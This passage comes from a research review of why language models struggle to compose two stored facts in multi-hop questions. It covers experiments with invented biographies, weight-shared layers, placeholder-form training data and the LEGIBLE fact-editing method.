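Word order may limit how far this carries over to English. "Russ, spouse, birth city" gives the head entity first, then the relations in the order the model needs them. In "the birth city of the spouse of Russ", the model reads the relations before it knows whom the question is about.

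### Biographies of invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* ran the test on English sentences instead of meaningless tokens. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and gave each person one friend and one enemy from the same group. Two-hop text covered only one group, so nobody in the other group appeared in it, even as a bridge entity.

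They then varied the kind of two-hop text used to pretrain a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested it on questions about the rest. The scores for exposed people are lenient because only the first token of the answer has to be right.

| Two-hop text in the original training | Example | Exposed people | People never in two-hop text |
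|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% | 1% |
| Names the friend | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. | 8% | 1% |
| Leaves the friend out | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | 62% | 1% |
| Both kinds, also as database-style entries | | 83% | 1% |

When trained without any two-hop text, the model recalled 97% of the single facts about people in the second group but answered only 1% of their two-hop questions correctly. Models with up to 774 million parameters did no better. In the best condition, when the model got both single facts right, it correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions about exposed people and none of those about the others. The compositionality gap was therefore 40% for exposed people and 100% for the others.

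The 1% result is stronger evidence than the 83% result. A sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" states the answer to a two-hop question. The researchers kept the test questions out of the fine-tuning, but the two-hop text in the original training drew on all the exposed people and may well have contained the answers. The model could then have recalled "Marcus Halloway's friend's birthplace" as one fact. Sentences that named Delia Crane didn't help on their own. This fits the recall explanation, because those sentences don't put the answer directly after the words of the question. The researchers suspect that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to compose facts.

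Because the two-hop text left less room for ordinary biographies, recall of single facts about the second group fell from 97% to 83% in the best condition and to 40% in another.

Since the second group never appeared in two-hop text in either position, the experiment is effectively an OO test. It can't show whether the model could have answered questions that used these people only in the first hop. Scores on new three-hop questions never exceeded 15%, so training on two hops didn't carry over to three.

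### Running the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to give both the same weights. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between layers improved their model's score on out-of-distribution questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of an eight-layer model the same weights as the bottom four, so information in effect passes through one set of four layers twice. This is a form of recurrence, the design that press reports attribute to GPT-6 Astra.

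| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, meaningless tokens | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, meaningless tokens | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, sentences from Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, sentences from Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

This is a large improvement, since the ordinary model's IO and OO scores on meaningless tokens were near zero. It also fits the proposed mechanism. With shared layers, the hidden state for the bridge entity came to resemble the state the model forms when it reads the entity's name. In the ordinary model, the two states were almost completely dissimilar.

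The remedy works less well when both facts are unfamiliar, and it depends on the size of the model. A four-layer model scored about 10% on the OO test. Zhang and colleagues report about 60% on OO and 80% on OI for the basic eight-layer version. These figures are lower than the best scores in the table, which probably come from a deeper model.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested how well models with shared layers could use new facts after grokking, and found that they may not generalise as expected. It also found that a model can reach high accuracy without the two-step mechanism, and can have the mechanism without grokking. A model that scores high on one set of facts may therefore fail to compose facts it learns later.

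### Showing single facts in the second position

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, from October 2026, reports a remedy that changes the training data but not the model. Davide and Leonardo Venuto presented each single-hop fact in two forms, the usual "Hay, birth city, Showing" and a version with a meaningless placeholder in front, "placeholder, Hay, birth city, Showing". The placeholder moved the relation to the position that the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. The extra examples contained no new two-hop facts.

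In a small dataset, with 200 entities and 20 relations, this closed the gap completely. The model eventually answered all the two-hop questions built from out-of-distribution facts. Three variations show what the result depended on:

- With the placeholder form for out-of-distribution facts only, the model failed on them. It needed to see the familiar facts in the same form.
- With the placeholder form for only some of the out-of-distribution facts, the improvement was partial.
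- With no two-hop examples at all, the model failed even on in-distribution facts, so the new form didn't teach composition by itself.

The Venutos suggest that the in-distribution facts act as a link because they appear both in two-hop examples and in the placeholder form. The model may learn to treat the two alike and then extend this to the other facts. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the placeholder moves a fact to a later position in the text, not to a higher layer in the model. The name Hay still enters at the lowest layer, so the lower layers could look up her birthplace as before. Measuring which layers did the lookup before and after the change would show whether the upper layers had gained a copy of the fact.

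The method also worked less well on the original dataset of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The model began to generalise much later and hadn't reached full accuracy when training stopped. When only some of the out-of-distribution facts had the placeholder form, it didn't generalise to them at all. The Venutos expect that the model would generalise fully with longer training, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

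### Writing a new fact so that the second hop can use it

Retraining a large model from scratch to teach it one fact is expensive. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (November 2026) looked for a way to add facts to existing models so that the models can combine them with other facts. Suppose a model learns by fine-tuning that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It can state this, but when asked who leads her country, it may name the leader of her old country or simply answer "Japan".

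Balesni and colleagues had suggested that failures like this could come from how the model learns each fact. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, but a two-hop question requires it to use Hay as the input to another lookup. The representation learned for producing the name may not work for that lookup.

Shi found evidence for this idea. Ordinary fine-tuning did not move the model's hidden state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" any closer to its usual state for the new country. Replacing only that state with the one the original model forms when it reads the new country's name raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from at most 28% to about 55%, so the model already had the knowledge for the second hop.

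The method, called LEGIBLE, builds this replacement into the training. If h is the model's state at the end of the phrase about Lena Hart's country, and e is the original model's state at the end of "This is about Japan", the training reduces

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

alongside the usual loss. This is the squared distance between the two states, scaled by the size of the target. Another term keeps the states for other people's countries where they were. The training uses no two-hop questions.

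The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions that combine a new first fact with a second fact the model had to recall from its original training. For comparison, it also shows accuracy on the same chains with the original facts.

| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
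| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

The models composed the new facts more often than the facts they had learned in their original training. The scores are generous, since they seem to count a question as answered if the model gets either of two wordings right. A stricter score, which rejects any reply that also names the bridge entity or the old answer, gives lower figures but the same ranking. For Qwen2.5 7B, the stricter score is 50% with LEGIBLE and 35% for the original facts.

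Shi also tested LEGIBLE on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real entities. Llama 3 8B scored 49% with LEGIBLE and 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, which is close to the 20% in the earlier study. It scored 67% when the question named the real entity directly, so a two-hop score much above 67% was unlikely.

The choice of target seems to matter more than having a target. When Shi changed only the target, pulling the state towards the vector the model uses to output the word "Japan", accuracy was 22–23% in the three smaller models. With the vector that represents the word as an input, before any processing, accuracy was 25–27%. These targets resemble the two that Balesni and colleagues tried, which helps explain why their extra training objective failed.

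LEGIBLE doesn't solve the case of Russ and Hay, because it needs a well-developed representation to copy. For Japan, it takes one from a model that already has it, but a model that has seen Hay in only a couple of invented facts has no such representation of her. The method also disturbs other knowledge, though less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Qwen2.5 7B kept 66% of its correct answers about the same relation for other people after LEGIBLE, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

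### From small models to large ones

The rule from the small models predicts most of what happened in the large ones that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned. The models failed on test chains of invented facts that had never appeared in two-hop examples, which is an OO test. In the questions about Scala, only the first fact was new. The second was a real fact that the model's original training text may well have used as a second hop, for instance in a sentence about the creator of the language some program is written in. That resembles an OI test, where the small models succeed. Balesni and colleagues didn't test a real first fact followed by an invented second one, where the rule predicts failure.

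The rule would also help explain why models composed better through countries than through years in SOCRATES, if facts about countries appear as second hops more often in training text than facts about years. Nobody has counted these appearances in a large model's training text, so this is a guess.

The small models differ from large ones in ways that could make them fail or succeed too easily. Training for 2 million steps at 512 examples per step repeats Wang and colleagues' dataset of about 314,000 examples more than 3,000 times. Few documents appear that often in a large model's training, though a well-known fact may appear thousands of times in different documents and roles. The invented facts are also random, whereas in real text, knowing that someone is a Finnish politician helps predict the person's birthplace, language and employer. These connections might give a model other ways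 to learn a reusable representation of the person.

The ratio of two-hop to single facts in training differs too. For the 450 chains with two-hop examples, Balesni and colleagues had 450 two-hop facts and 900 single facts, a ratio of 0.5, compared with 7.2 in the small-model experiments. A low ratio does little to favour composition over memorisation, as they acknowledge. A higher ratio might not have improved results on their test questions, though, since Wang and colleagues found no transfer to out-of-distribution facts at any ratio they tried.

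Ye and colleagues call their results preliminary guidance for large models, not a full explanation. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* makes the stronger claim that no number of parameters can make up for missing practice. Gemini 3 Pro's success on questions that lead from an atomic number to a prizewinner is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that claim. Either the model's training text used such facts for second hops more often than expected, or large models can sometimes do without that practice.

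To separate these possibilities, researchers could train a model of several billion parameters on ordinary text with a few thousand invented facts mixed in from the start, and include half of those facts in second-hop phrases about other invented people. If the model could later use only that half as second hops, the rule would hold well beyond toy models. If it could use both halves, something in ordinary text must provide the training that the small models lacked.
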